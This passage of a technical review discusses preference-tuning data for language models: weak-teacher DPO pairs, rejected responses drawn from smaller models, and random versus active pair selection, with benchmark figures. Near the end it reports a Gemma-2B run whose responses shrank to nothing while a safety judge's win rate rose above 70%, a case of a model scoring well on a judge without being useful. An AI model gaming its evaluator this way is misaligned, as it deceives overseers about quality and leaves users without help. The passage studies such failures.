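In a small experiment, Llama-3.2-3B normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per response. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings reduced this to about 4.4, but DPO on pairs in which three headings beat two raised it to 81. Reversing the labels brought the number down to 1.1. Pairs with three headings on each side left it at 6.1, so they taught the model nothing about headings, as the DPO gradient predicts. The jump to 81 also shows a danger, because the model learned to write more headings without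 learning when to stop, and it ended up turning nearly every word into a heading.

For a realistic test, Geng and colleagues used the 271,000 prompts of the Tülu 3 preference dataset, for which GPT-4o had picked winners among responses from strong models. They replaced every preferred response with one from a three-billion-parameter Qwen model and every rejected response with one from a 1.5-billion-parameter version. Training on these pairs raised an eight-billion-parameter model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, while training on the original dataset raised it to 63.0. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's response in 80.5% of the new pairs, and relabelling them with GPT-4o's choices did not raise the average further (62.9).

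Geng and colleagues then made 21 datasets from all possible pairings of seven Qwen models. Performance rose with the rated gap until the larger model's average score was about 0.55 points above the smaller one's, on a five-point scale, and then levelled off. Melikidze and colleagues measured the gap differently, so this doesn't necessarily conflict with their finding that random pairs, which had a gap of 0.96, did much worse than pairs with gaps above 2.5. Geng and colleagues subtracted the smaller model's average score from the larger one's, so pairs in which the smaller model did better count as negative. Melikidze and colleagues had a judge pick the winner of each pair, so every gap is positive. Two equally good models would have a gap of zero by the first method and could easily have a gap of 1 by the second.

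Two of the 21 datasets made the model worse. In both, the preferred responses came from the largest Qwen model, with 72 billion parameters, and the rejected ones from a model with 32 or 14 billion. The probabilities of both responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the model's own, because training then makes good behaviour less likely.

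Their theory explains how two weak teachers can improve a stronger student. In a simplified classification task, let $\theta^*$ be the ideal weights and let $\hat\theta_c$ and $\hat\theta_r$ be the weights of the better and worse teacher, all scaled to length 1. The student learns to prefer the better teacher's answers to the worse one's. When the teachers agree, their contributions cancel. When they disagree, the update on average moves the student's weights along

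$$\hat\theta_c - \hat\theta_r, \qquad\text{and}\qquad (\hat\theta_c-\hat\theta_r)^\top\theta^* = \alpha_c-\alpha_r$$

where $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely each teacher's weights align with the ideal ones. The right-hand side is positive whenever the first teacher is better, however weak both are.

The size of the improvement depends on how the teachers' errors are related. In one example, the student is right about 80% of the time, the teachers are right about 70% and 60% of the time, and the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's. If the teachers' errors are also unrelated to each other, stopping training at the best point raises the student's accuracy only from 79.5% to 79.8%, and training indefinitely would lower it to about 58%. If the worse teacher makes the same kinds of error as the better one, but more of them, most of the errors cancel in the difference between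 the teachers and the student can reach 87%. This may be one reason to pair models from the same family.

Developers have since used the idea. In slides titled *Research in the Wild*, Geng and Lambert (2026) describe how the training data for the open model Olmo 3 combined pairs of this kind with judged pairs in which the rejected response was the worst in a pool that always included weak models. SmolLM3 uses a similar recipe. Geng and Lambert also list problems that the research had not revealed. For example, Olmo 3 did better on tests of hallucination but seemed to hallucinate more in use, which they trace to length bias. As with the headings, a model can learn any difference between the two sets of responses, including unintended ones.

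### Rejected responses from smaller models

A rejected response can be useful for reasons other than being much worse than the preferred one. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept the preferred responses fixed and changed only the source of the rejected ones. The students, Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, first learned to imitate a stronger model and then trained with DPO. On programming tasks, the preferred response was always a correct program and the rejected one always failed at least one test.

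In all 18 comparisons on programming tasks, a smaller model's mistakes worked better as rejected responses than the student's own, and the results on mathematics pointed the same way. The team also mixed the two sources for the 14-billion-parameter student. Its success rate rose from 59.7% when all the mistakes were student-scale to 63.3% when they all came from a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The smaller models also needed between 0.9% and 50.1% as much computation.

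Cai and colleagues suggest that the student's own mistakes are often too similar to correct answers. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. One wrong program returns the smallest number. Another returns the largest number unless every number is negative. The second program shares almost all of its code with a correct one, so lowering its probability also lowers the probability of much of the correct program.

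To test this, they had each source write eight candidates per prompt and selected mistakes that the student's reference model considered either likely or unlikely. They kept only prompts where the likely and unlikely mistakes passed the same share of tests and had nearly the same length. For one source, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the student's success rate was 63.1% with unlikely mistakes and 61.9% with likely ones. The success rate was also higher with unlikely mistakes for every other source. The measured quality gap within pairs was the same for both kinds of mistake, so the difference must come from something else about the text.

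Part of the benefit depended little on comparing two answers to the same question. When the team moved the rejected programs to unrelated prompts, the students still did up to 1.3 points better than with random gibberish as the rejected text. Even programs with scrambled tokens worked slightly better than gibberish. The near-miss explanation also remains tentative, because measurements taken during training, such as the implicit gap, did not consistently predict which source would work best.

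### Random selection as a baseline

Active selection looks much less useful in a study where a single model wrote all the candidates. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with one active rule under the same labelling budget. It tested four models with up to seven billion parameters, using online DPO, in which the language model being trained keeps producing new responses for a judge to compare.

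The rule has two stages. It first keeps the prompts on which the model is most uncertain, measured by

$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\pi_\theta\big(y^{(m)}\mid x\big)$$

where $y^{(1)},\dots,y^{(M)}$ are the model's own responses to prompt $x$. As written, the formula adds up log-probabilities over whole responses, so it also favours prompts with long answers. From the remaining prompts, the rule picks the pairs with the widest implicit gap.

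The rule gave no consistent gain. The table shows win rates against the starting model on harmlessness prompts, averaged over three random seeds, for two of the stronger judges.

| Model | Skywork judge: random | Skywork judge: active | GPT-5-mini judge: random | GPT-5-mini judge: active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% | 72.7% | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% | 85.1% | 66.4% |
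| Gemma-2B | 73.6% | 72.7% | 68.5% | 65.1% |

With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection beat the active rule for all three models, once by almost 19 points. The active rule did better on a separate measure of general ability, average accuracy across seven standard benchmarks. With the same judge, its models gained between 0.7 and 1.2 points on that average, compared with 0.5 or less for random selection.

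The clearest benefit of the active rule was protection against collapses in benchmark accuracy. With a safety reward model as the judge, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points under random selection and none under the active rule. With a weak general reward model, it lost 12.4 and 0.4 points. Llama-3.2-3B showed the same pattern with the weak judge, losing 11.5 and 0.9 points. The standard deviations under random selection were larger than the average losses, which suggests that a few runs failed badly while others were fine. Each setting had three seeds, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

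These collapses also show that a model can have a high win rate even when its responses are useless. In one Gemma-2B run, responses shrank until every one in a sample was empty, while the win rate with the safety judge rose above 70%.

The result provides little evidence about close pairs, because the rule chose uncertain prompts but then took the pairs within them that the model already separated most widely. If the model already orders such a pair correctly, it has little to learn from the label, and Huang and colleagues' alignment potential would rank many of these pairs near the bottom. Oh and colleagues also did not test the gap-seeking rules of Melikidze and colleagues or ActiveDPO, which *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes as choosing pairs from the gradients of the model being trained.

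Where the candidate responses come from may matter as much as the rule for choosing pairs. Melikidze and colleagues could draw on responses from both a 0.5-billion-parameter model and one more than a thousand times as large. By contrast, Oh and colleagues had only several attempts by one model, which probably differ much less in quality, so a better rule would have helped less.

The active rule also took 20.2 times as long as random selection, with one cycle of selection and training lasting 181 seconds instead of 9. With a cheap AI judge, a developer could use that time to label many more random pairs. If the rule reduced the number of labels needed from human experts, the savings could exceed the cost of three minutes of computing.
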